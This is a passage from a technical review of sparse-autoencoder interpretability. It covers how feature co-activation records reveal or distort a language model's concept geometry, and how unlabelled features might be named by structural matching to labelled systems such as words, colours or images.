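| PMI (bits) | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Phi | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Coupling | 0 | 0.69 |

PMI and phi both show an association between onions and ovens, but the coupling is zero because recipes explain the whole association. Couplings correct only for causes that the record includes. If the dictionary had no feature for recipes, the coupling between onions and ovens would be 0.38. Couplings also don't remove a direct association between two concepts, such as snow and cold, even if the model represents them on separate surfaces.

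Like PMI and phi, couplings can't break ties between labels, because fitting them by maximum likelihood uses only the pairwise counts and the number of inputs. An exact fit would require a sum over every possible firing pattern, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has $2^{32{,}768}$ of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues instead used an approximation that predicts each feature from all the others.

### What the couplings should look like

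Each way of representing a surface should leave a different pattern in the couplings:

| | Features in the group | Features that fire at one point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the dimensions needed to contain the surface | All of them | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, changing gradually along the surface | Mixed |

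Bhalla, Fel and colleagues summarise the last column with a score from −1 to +1, the average sign of the couplings in the group. Suppose four features cover a circle, and each has a positive coupling with its two neighbours and a negative one with the feature opposite. Four of the six couplings are positive and two are negative, so the score is $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

To find groups, they ignored the signs of the couplings and looked for sets of strongly coupled features. This works better for concepts such as days of the week, because the mutual exclusion of "Monday" and "Tuesday" now counts as evidence that they belong together.

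But exclusion is hard to detect between rare features. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together on about one token in 100 million. Even in 500 million tokens, chance would produce about five shared firings, so seeing none would be only moderately strong evidence of exclusion. If the dictionary also had a feature for day names in general, the analyst could get stronger evidence by checking whether "Monday" and "Tuesday" exclude each other on the tokens where the general feature fires.

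### Shapes with a known answer

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They made 48 surfaces, six versions each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen surfaces, plus a little noise. They then trained top-k dictionaries of 512 features, with $K$ ranging from 3 to 25.

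Capture was best when $K$ was about 4. At larger values, more features fired at each point and the dictionaries moved towards dilution. But the couplings separated the surfaces most clearly when $K$ was roughly 8 to 16. Below that range, different surfaces shared features and the groups were weak, while above it, the features for a single surface split into several groups.

Rebuilding the data from each group of features recovered the original shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips. The couplings showed which features belonged together, but rebuilding the shapes also required the decoder directions, which an anonymous record leaves out.

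The test also left out the main difficulty in real text, which is separating features that share a surface from features that only share a topic. This is the reason for using the Ising model, but the test data contained no topics. The four surfaces in each data point were chosen at random, so no two surfaces tended to appear together.

### Nine features in Llama

For the real model, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens from the Pile. None of them captured the surfaces compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added well beyond the number of dimensions each surface needed, which is a sign of dilution.

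For example, some of the features for years responded to the last digit, firing on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. If neighbouring features overlapped, their co-firing would probably suggest a cylinder, with the last digit running around it and the decades along it. The years themselves form a single sequence that winds around that cylinder. So, as with grid cells, the shape suggested by co-firing could differ from the shape of the concept.

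The researchers then compared five ways of measuring how closely two features are related. They chose three surfaces (colours, days and temperature) and used labelled examples to find the three best features for each. A good measure should give high values to pairs of features from the same surface and low values to pairs from different surfaces.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
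| Ising coupling | Firing, with the other features taken into account | Among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | The share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires | Among the clearest |
| PMI | Joint firing relative to chance | Between the clearest and the failures |
| Correlation of activation strengths | How strongly both features fire | Failed |
| Decoder similarity | The angle between decoder directions | Failed |

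It makes sense that decoder similarity fails here, because under capture the directions that span a surface may be almost at right angles, and under tiling the features for adjacent regions don't have to point in similar directions. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that decoder directions and co-occurrence groups agree more than chance predicts across a whole dictionary, since a broad tendency can easily fail to hold for nine particular features.

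The test was very small, though, with only nine features, while the dictionaries have at least 32,768. The nine features form 36 pairs, of which nine are from the same surface. Days, colours and temperatures are different subjects, so a measure that only grouped features by subject would pass. The test did not measure whether the couplings put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Since conditional co-activation, a simple ratio, also did well, the result gives little reason to prefer the more complicated Ising model.

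In a separate comparison, the researchers displayed the surfaces for days and colours in several ways. The space spanned by the features' decoder directions reproduced the continuous shape more faithfully than the features' activations did. So even activation strengths, which contain more information than ones and zeros recording whether each feature fired, were not the best way to see the shape.

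There is better evidence that the shapes don't depend on one particular dictionary. Individual features from different autoencoders matched poorly, but the autoencoders agreed closely when compared only on activations on a given surface. This supports looking for relations among features. It also makes the question of which concept each feature represents less clear, because another dictionary may divide the same range of temperatures differently.

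### Mixed features and new names

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues warn that recovering surfaces from a finished dictionary is unreliable. Some features respond to parts of more than one concept (mixed selectivity), which blurs the boundaries between groups. Place cells with two fields cause a similar problem, but the solution there relies on other cells covering the same areas well. The researchers describe their method as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

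In one such attempt, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun trained dictionaries in which fixed blocks of directions switch on together. On artificial data, these dictionaries recovered surfaces better than a standard sparse autoencoder did. In the vision model DINOv3, most blocks used two to four dimensions. An analyst no longer has to infer which directions belong together, but still has to find out what each block represents. Fel and colleagues recognised one block as representing arches by looking at the images that activated it.

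The same need arises with the surfaces that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found without labelled examples. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, their method produced separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew about. It also produced a surface they had not seen before, which they called "epistemic uncertainty" because it tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This shows that co-activation can lead researchers to something new.

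They do not explain how they chose the name, but it could not have come from the couplings, which contain no information about science or measurement. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same work, shows that the features already had text labels. On the temperature surface, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Without those labels, an analyst might be able to order the features but could not tell which end was cold. The features for measurement error might also form a line with much the same couplings, and nothing in either line would show which one represented temperature.

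## When does co-firing mislead?

Most of the limits described so far concern information that an anonymous co-activation record omits, such as how strongly a value-coding feature fires. But the record can also misrepresent the model, because it describes the features of only one dictionary. That dictionary may divide the model's activity in the wrong places or leave a feature silent where its concept is present. An analyst with only the record may not notice these errors, because badly chosen features can also produce orderly statistics.

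### Concepts that always occur together

When two concepts always occur together, reconstruction alone can't separate them, and the pressure for sparsity favours merging them into one feature. The co-activation record then has a single column for both concepts, even though the model represents them separately.

Few concepts coincide this exactly, so it matters how much overlap a dictionary can tolerate. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, derive a threshold. They write the activations as $X = HV$, where each row of $V$ is the direction of one concept and each row of $H$ lists how strongly the concepts are present on one token. The analyst has $X$ and wants $V$. If $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which concept $i$ is present and $n_{ij}$ the number on which $i$ and $j$ are both present, the threshold applies to the largest overlap between any two concepts:

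$$\rho_2 = \max_{i\neq j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that $X$ determines the concepts' directions almost exactly if $\rho_2$ is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of concepts. The proof also assumes that each token contains few concepts, that concepts are reasonably strong when present, and that their directions are nearly at right angles. In a simulation with 256 concepts, the threshold was $1/16$, or about 6%. The share of concepts that their training method recovered fell sharply as $\rho_2$ approached that value.

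Language is unlikely to meet this condition. With 16,384 concepts, the threshold would be $1/128$, or about 0.8%. If 100 of them were present on every token, one concept would appear with another about 0.6% of the time by chance. And since every Monday is a day of the week, "day of the week" accompanies "Monday" 100% of the time.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for recovery, so exceeding the threshold doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong. But $n_{ij}/n_i$ is the same conditional co-activation that did well at finding features on the same surface. The theorem therefore offers the least assurance that the features are right for the pairs with the strongest co-activation, which seem most informative to an analyst.

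### Theorems that leave out the names

Chen and colleagues' identifiability theorem states when data determine the hidden quantities behind them. Even if all its conditions hold, the data don't determine the order or scale of the concepts. Swapping two rows of $V$ along with the matching columns of $H$ gives the same $X$, and so does doubling a direction and halving its strengths. The theorem also allows one concept to be split among several features.

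*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a related theorem about two dictionaries trained separately on the same data. If no two features always fire together, and certain other conditions hold, the dictionaries have nearly the same directions and activations. They may still reverse some directions and list the features in different orders, so feature 3450 in one could be feature 12 in the other.

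An identifiability theorem can therefore show that a feature is reproducible, but not what it represents. Nelson and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure whether two dictionaries agree, but can't measure whether either matches the model's true concepts unless they already know those concepts.

These results go back to a problem that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues studied in image models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). The aim of disentanglement is to learn separate factors, such as an object's colour and position, from unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the data and the learning method.

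The simplest example has two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Like $z_1$ and $z_2$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Changing either $z$ changes both $u$'s, but a process that makes images from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to make exactly the same images from $u_1$ and $u_2$, so no collection of images can show which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any independent factors with continuous distributions, including distributions that a rotation would change.

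Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels.

Dictionary learning avoids this result by assuming sparsity. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are usually zero, an input that contains only $z_1$ has one nonzero $z$ but two nonzero $u$'s, so a method biased toward few active features will select the $z$'s. But the same bias can make a dictionary misrepresent overlapping concepts.

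### When an implication looks like exclusion

*A is for Absorption* shows this with a toy model of four concepts. Their directions are at right angles, and each concept has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Concept 0 is present on 25% of inputs, and concepts 1, 2 and 3 are each present on 5%. When the concepts occur independently, a sparse autoencoder with four features learns one feature per concept.

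The researchers then made concept 1 occur only where concept 0 was also present, just as every token "short" is also a token that starts with S. Concept 1 was still present on 5% of inputs. The features for concepts 2 and 3 stayed the same, but the feature for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present. Instead, the feature for concept 1 added the directions for both concepts to the reconstruction.

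This absorption still gives a perfect reconstruction, and it lowers the sparsity penalty in the same way that merging features does. The effect on the record is drastic, as the expected counts for 10,000 inputs show:

| | Concepts 0 and 1 | Learned features 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with each | 2,500 and 500 | 2,000 and 500 |
| Inputs with both | 500 | 0 |
| PMI (bits) | 2 | −∞ |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |

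Concept 1 implies concept 0 in the data, but feature 1 never fires with feature 0. Their overlap coefficient is therefore 0, when it should be 1 for a narrow concept inside a broad one. Second-order similarity could still show that the two features are related, since they may fire with many of the same neighbours. But features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" also share neighbours without firing together, so an analyst could mistake a category and its member for two alternatives.

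In real dictionaries, a broad feature often fails to fire on only some of the narrower cases, which makes absorption harder to notice. Feature 6510 in one Gemma Scope dictionary fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

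To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers switched off feature 1085, which had a large effect on how well the model could name the first letter of "short". Once they had removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, switching it off made no significant difference. The model therefore still represents the first letter of "short", even though the feature that seems to stand for it does not fire. The researchers found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

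### When there are too few features

A dictionary that is too small can also distort concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer features than there are concepts tends to mix correlated concepts. They call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

One toy model has two concepts but only one feature. Concept 1 is present on 25% of inputs, and concept 2 is present on 20% of those inputs and no others. Ideally, the feature would represent only concept 1.

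A short calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose the feature's direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from concept 1 towards concept 2, and that the encoder and decoder both use this direction, without offsets. Concept 1 is present alone on 20% of inputs and with concept 2 on 5%, so the average squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.30 - 0.20\cos^2\theta - 0.05(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$$

where 0.30 is the average squared length of an input. If the feature represents concept 1 perfectly, $\theta = 0$ and the error is 0.050. The error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, at an angle of about 13 degrees, where it falls to 0.038. The feature then contains about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1, which is close to what Chanin and colleagues found in the trained autoencoder. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed feature fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure one.

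For the same reason, a record of ones and zeros doesn't show this kind of hedging. If concept 2 can also occur without concept 1, the mixed feature may fire faintly on those inputs too, a form of mixed selectivity. Some of concept 2's neighbours then appear in the record as neighbours of concept 1. A strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this when the correlation between the concepts is weak, but it doesn't help when the correlation is negative. In that case, the feature includes a negative amount of concept 2.

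To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old features had been hedging, they should have changed along the directions of the new features, which now covered some of the concepts the old ones had mixed in. Across Gemma-2-2b dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer, but even the largest showed some.

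Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which were designed to reduce absorption, face the same tradeoff within one dictionary. They require the first features to rebuild the input without the rest. This discourages absorption, but it makes those first features act as a very small dictionary, which hedges more.

### Another run, another record

A dictionary also depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia-160M. All nine used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

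To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The first two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Across all nine, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

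Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. Its closest partner in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, often in non-English text. So each dictionary probably misses some meaningful features that another would find.

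Co-activation counts differ more between dictionaries than single features do, because each count depends on two features. If 42% of features have a counterpart in another dictionary, both features have one in only $0.42^2$, or about 18%, of pairs.

Even a dictionary whose directions are the same in every run may not produce the same record. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the inputs equally well with different sets of active features. For example, suppose three features have the directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Then

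$$(2, 1) = 2\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{d}_1 + \sqrt2\,\mathbf{d}_3$$

Each version uses two features and has no error. Feature 1 fires with feature 2 in one record and with feature 3 in the other.

Nelson and colleagues measured this kind of instability in top-k dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active on each token. After matching the features of two runs, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between the directions, but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.40 between the sets of active features. This means the two runs shared about 23 of the 40 active features on each token. The 40 features form 780 co-firing pairs and the 23 shared features form 253, so about two-thirds of the co-firing pairs in one run would be missing from the other.

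Larger groupings seem more stable than individual features. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that groups of features persist across training runs, and the dictionaries for Llama agreed closely on surfaces even though their individual features matched poorly. Differences between runs therefore weaken claims about particular features more than they weaken the claim that co-activation groups features by subject.

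### One adjective, many changes

Sets of active features are also unstable within a single dictionary. Bolik and colleagues compared the features active on the word "shovel" in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun, and the losses grew as the researchers added more adjectives, up to five. They had expected the original features to stay active and colour features to join them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

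Co-firing records could falsely suggest that two concepts exclude each other. If the "tool" feature doesn't fire when a shovel is yellow, the "tool" and "yellow" features will seem mutually exclusive even though both concepts are present.

Absorption, in which a feature for yellow objects might take over from more general ones, is unlikely to be the main cause, because Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar losses in Matryoshka dictionaries. Some of the loss seems to come from features that were only just active. In the middle layers of one model, about 60% of the lost features had already fired in an earlier layer. Of these, roughly 80% had encoder values near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. A binary record of which features fire can't distinguish a feature that falls just below its threshold from one that the model actively suppresses.

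Bolik and colleagues also compared the overlap between sets of active features with people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They found almost no correlation. The overlap followed the similarity of the model's activations much more closely. Concepts might therefore be organised differently in an accurate co-activation record than in the labels people would give them.

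### Features that fire together but act differently

Even in a stable dictionary without absorption or hedging, firing together is only one way features can be alike. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) relates co-firing to two other kinds of similarity. Its measures are meant for comparing features from different dictionaries, but the formulas work equally well within one.

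Decoder similarity is the cosine between two features' directions. Activation similarity compares when and how strongly they fire:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The result is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. Causal similarity compares how removing each feature's contribution changes the model's output.

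Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a dictionary splits one concept into two features with the same direction, one for the first half of each document and one for the second. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two features at right angles that always fire equally strongly have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. Li and colleagues found that directions and co-occurrence groups tend to agree in trained dictionaries, but this agreement is not mathematically guaranteed.

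Co-activation does limit causal similarity if the output responds linearly to the activations. In that case, adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ always changes the output by $J\mathbf{v}$, where $J$ is a fixed matrix. Removing feature $j$ changes the output by $-h_jJ\mathbf{d}_j$. Comparing these changes for two features over all inputs gives

$$\text{causal similarity}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\times\cos(J\mathbf{d}_j, J\mathbf{d}_k)$$

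A cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the causal similarity can't be larger in magnitude than the activation similarity. Features A and B from the first example fired on 200 and 100 tokens and shared 50. If each always fires with the same strength, their activation similarity is $50/\sqrt{200\times100} \approx 0.35$. Their causal similarity is then between −0.35 and 0.35, and the firing record can't narrow that range. Two features that always fire together could reinforce each other, cancel each other out or affect unrelated parts of the output.

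A low bound on causal similarity doesn't show that two features have different effects. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire on the same token, so their causal similarity is 0. Yet both might make "morning" more likely as the next word, by the same amount. They score 0 because this effect occurs on different inputs.

Language models are also not linear, so the matrix $J$ changes from one input to the next, and the formula becomes an approximation for small changes. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a similar bound for this case, but it weights each joint firing by how sensitive the output is to each feature, and an anonymous record doesn't contain those sensitivities.

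### Firing together and forming a meaning

Features for "star" and "coffee" can fire together because a text mentions both or because it mentions Starbucks. *PolySAE* tries to separate these cases by adding terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder. Each pair term adds a vector scaled by the product of the two activations, so it can represent something that neither feature contributes alone.

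The researchers trained this kind of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, then compared the strength of each pair's term with the number of tokens on which both features fired in a million web texts. The correlation was only 0.06, which suggests that how often two features fire together is a very poor guide to how strongly they interact. In a standard autoencoder, the covariance of activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often features fired together, which is unsurprising because covariance depends heavily on joint firing.

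It is less certain that the learned interactions represent composition. All the pair terms draw on a small set of shared components, so even two features that never fire together can receive a strong interaction. Such pairs would lower the correlation even if their interactions meant nothing. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 interactions by how well they matched the combined concept their two features implied, and only 12% scored above 0.9.

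The researchers also tried to steer the model towards 27 combined concepts. For example, they used features for "Canada" and "oil" to make it mention the Keystone pipeline. Steering raised the intended word's rank among the model's predictions in 230 of 324 tests. But they steered by adding the two features' ordinary directions, without the pair term, so the result is only indirect evidence about the interactions.

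### What better dictionaries could repair

Some of these faults come from current training methods. Nelson and colleagues let activations be negative, so that one feature could represent both a direction and its opposite. For Pythia-160M, this raised the similarity between the active sets of different runs from 0.40 to 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than top-k dictionaries did. Chen and colleagues designed a training method that was more consistent than top-k, but the older penalty was more consistent than their method in three of four comparisons.

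Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more reliable record of which features fire. Nelson and colleagues also combined an encoder that refines its answer over several steps with a penalty on features that are hard to tell apart when they fire together. On one artificial dataset, different runs produced almost identical active sets, with a similarity of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of those tested, but the similarity was only 0.38, slightly below that of the standard top-k dictionary. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is the difficulty of finding a good solution during training.

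In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined whether the encoder or the dictionary is the main problem by training autoencoders on artificial data with certain combinations of concepts and testing them on new ones. For example, the training data might combine concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test combines 1 with 3. The encoders had adapted to the training combinations and performed poorly on the new ones. Co-activation patterns on unfamiliar text could therefore partly reflect which concepts occurred together in the dictionary's training data.

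Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that worked out each input from scratch. This did not solve the problem while the procedure used the learned directions, many of which were badly wrong. When they gave it the true directions, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every scale they tested. Better ways of learning directions could therefore remove much of the distortion, at least when concepts combine as simply as they did in these simulations.

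Even with a better dictionary, researchers couldn't separate two concepts that always occur together without texts in which only one appears, or some further assumption. Joint firing still wouldn't measure composition or effects on output.

A perfect dictionary also wouldn't put the features in a meaningful order. Paulo and Belrose could match features between runs because they had the features' directions, as could Nelson and colleagues. An analyst with only anonymous records from two perfect dictionaries would have to work out from the firing patterns that feature 3450 in one was feature 12 in the other.

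## Can unlabelled features be named by matching them to a labelled system?

Suppose feature 12 in one dictionary is already labelled "Arabic script". If an analyst could work out from firing patterns that feature 3450 in another dictionary is the same feature, it would get the same label. The labelled system could also be English vocabulary, since words occur together in regular patterns too and their meanings are known. The analyst would match the two systems using only the relations within each, then copy the labels across. Researchers have tried this on words, colours, images and whole texts, with results ranging from almost perfect to no better than chance.

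### Three features and three words

Suppose three unlabelled features represent snow, skiing and beaches. The analyst knows the distance between each pair of features, perhaps calculated from phi, and between each pair of the words "snow", "ski" and "beach", calculated from ordinary text. Features 1 and 2 are 5 apart, features 1 and 3 are 3 apart, and features 2 and 3 are 7 apart. "Snow" and "ski" are 2 apart, "ski" and "beach" are 5 apart, and "snow" and "beach" are 6 apart.

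There are six ways to assign the words to the features. For each one, the analyst compares every distance between two features with the distance between their assigned words, squares the difference and adds up the results:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ski | beach | snow | (5−5)² + (3−2)² + (7−6)² | 2 |
| snow | beach | ski | (5−6)² + (3−2)² + (7−5)² | 6 |
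| ski | snow | beach | (5−2)² + (3−5)² + (7−6)² | 14 |
| snow | ski | beach | (5−2)² + (3−6)² + (7−5)² | 22 |
| beach | snow | ski | (5−6)² + (3−5)² + (7−2)² | 30 |
| beach | ski | snow | (5−5)² + (3−6)² + (7−2)² | 34 |

The correct assignment has the lowest total, even though two of its three distances are slightly off.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching applies the same test to systems of any size. Let $D_{ik}$ be the distance between features $i$ and $k$, and $D'_{jl}$ the distance between words $j$ and $l$. The method looks for the weights $\eta_{ij}$ that minimise

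$$\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\big(D_{ik}-D'_{jl}\big)^2\,\eta_{ij}\,\eta_{kl}$$

Here $\eta_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $i$ that goes to word $j$. With three features and three words, each feature has a total weight of $1/3$ and each word receives $1/3$. A one-to-one assignment is a special case, for which the formula gives $2/9$ of the total in the table. The method can also split a feature among several words, so it can compare systems of different sizes.

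Now suppose "beach" is 5 from both "snow" and "ski", which are still 2 apart, and feature 2 is likewise 5 from features 1 and 3, which are 2 apart. Feature 2 must be "beach", but features 1 and 3 can be "snow" and "ski" in either order. Both assignments fit perfectly because swapping the two words is only a relabelling, so the distances can't show which order is right. Splitting features 1 and 3 evenly between the two words raises the mismatch from 0 to 0.89, so a compromise between the two perfect answers is worse than either. Large problems are hard to solve for the same reason, because a program that improves its match in small steps can get stuck at a poor one that every small change makes worse.

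In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) consider two models that represent the same kind of data and agree on the distances between data points. They prove that there is only one correct match exactly when no rearrangement of the data preserves both the distances and how common each kind of data point is. Data spread evenly over a sphere have many correct matches, because any rotation preserves both, while data concentrated around three suitably placed points on the sphere have only one. They also prove that the match is unique for almost all distributions, since a tiny irregularity is enough to break a symmetry.

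Near-symmetries still cause errors in practice. Syrota and colleagues aligned pairs of models trained on photographs of celebrities, a collection that looks much the same if every picture is flipped left to right. Gromov-Wasserstein matching alone failed in ten of 35 attempts. Adding a simpler comparison, based on each item's distances to all the others, reduced the failures to seven. In every failed attempt, the method matched most faces to their mirror images.

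The two systems also have to measure distance in the same way. When both models were trained on the same images of digits or clothes, the full method matched at least 99% of new images correctly. For models trained with different assumptions, it matched only 35% and 68% when it used straight-line distances between the models' vectors. The better distances came from the models' decoders, which an anonymous record does not include.

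### Translation without a bilingual dictionary

Modern blind matching began with translation. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, built bilingual dictionaries from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. Their method trains a matrix to move English word vectors into the space of, say, Spanish ones. It also trains a second network to tell the moved vectors from real Spanish ones, and adjusts the matrix until the network no longer can. It then uses frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary, and calculates the rotation that best aligns these pairs.

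Conneau and colleagues reported good results even for English paired with Russian and Chinese. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) then tested the method on more languages. It also tested a version that starts from words spelled the same in both languages, such as names. The table shows how often each version's top translation was correct.

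| English to | No known pairs | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

A much larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not help. But about one run in ten for Greek, Finnish and Estonian did roughly as well as those for Turkish, so the vectors must have contained useful information that the search usually missed. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) similarly found that earlier methods scored 0% on pairs such as English and Japanese because the initial match was too poor for later steps to improve.

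Even for Spanish, accuracy fell close to zero when the English vectors came from one kind of text, such as parliamentary debates, and the Spanish vectors came from another, such as medical documents. It also fell close to zero when the researchers used skip-gram for English and a related algorithm for Spanish. Similarly, a co-activation record from web text with one-token windows might not match word counts from Wikipedia with longer windows, even if the features and words represent the same concepts.

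### Objects and colours

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether matching could link what people see with what they hear and read. They built three systems from co-occurrence counts: one from words in 840 billion tokens of web text, one from objects in about 9 million images, and one from sounds in 2 million short audio clips. Objects in the same image are closely analogous to features that fire in the same window.

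They converted each set of counts into vectors and calculated how similar every two concepts were within each system. For any proposed match, they could then measure how well the two sets of similarities correlated. If structure is informative, matches with more correct pairs should have higher correlations. They sampled up to 10,000 matches at each level of accuracy and measured how closely accuracy and correlation went together. For text and images, the relationship strengthened with the number of concepts:

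| Number of concepts | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between accuracy and fit | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Wrongly swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as two fruits, lowered the fit by an average of 0.16%, while swapping a fruit with a musical instrument lowered it by 1.31%. An analyst is therefore more likely to confuse Arabic with Hebrew than with computer code.

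Roads and Love already knew the correct match and tested whether the fit would indicate it, rather than searching for the best match. They found that even with many concepts, some wrong matches can fit better than the correct one.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) carried out the search in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They compared similarities among 93 colours as judged by 426 people with typical colour vision, as judged by two GPT models given each colour as a code, and as calculated in LAB, a standard mathematical colour space. They ran the matching program 500 times without colour labels, kept the solution with the smallest mismatch between the similarities, and used the labels only to score it.

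| Compared with typical human vision | Correlation of similarities | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get about 1% of the colours right. GPT-4's result shows that human colour similarity is irregular enough for most colours to have a recognisable position. LAB's correlation of 0.71 was only slightly below GPT-4's, but LAB was almost useless for identifying individual colours. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but more correct matches, and its incorrect matches tended to be between similar colours.

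### Pictures and captions

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, matched images to words. For each of ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for the images and a language model's vectors for phrases that name the class. They searched the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible assignments for the one that best preserved the distances between classes. With one combination of models, neither trained on paired images and text, the best assignment was always completely correct. Two common approximate methods stopped at worse assignments and got 34% and 38% of the classes right.

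The researchers made the task easier by sorting the images by class before averaging them. When a program grouped the images instead, at most 51% received the correct label, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy also fell for larger sets of classes, even though the researchers had selected classes whose distances in the two models already agreed, which an analyst with unlabelled data could not do.

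*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matches images to captions without using classes. It groups separate sets of images and captions into 30 clusters each, then matches the clusters. It uses that rough match to propose pairs of individual images and captions, then repeatedly improves the pairs and the rotation between the two spaces. For one combination of models, this raised accuracy on the ten-class task from 37% to 69%.

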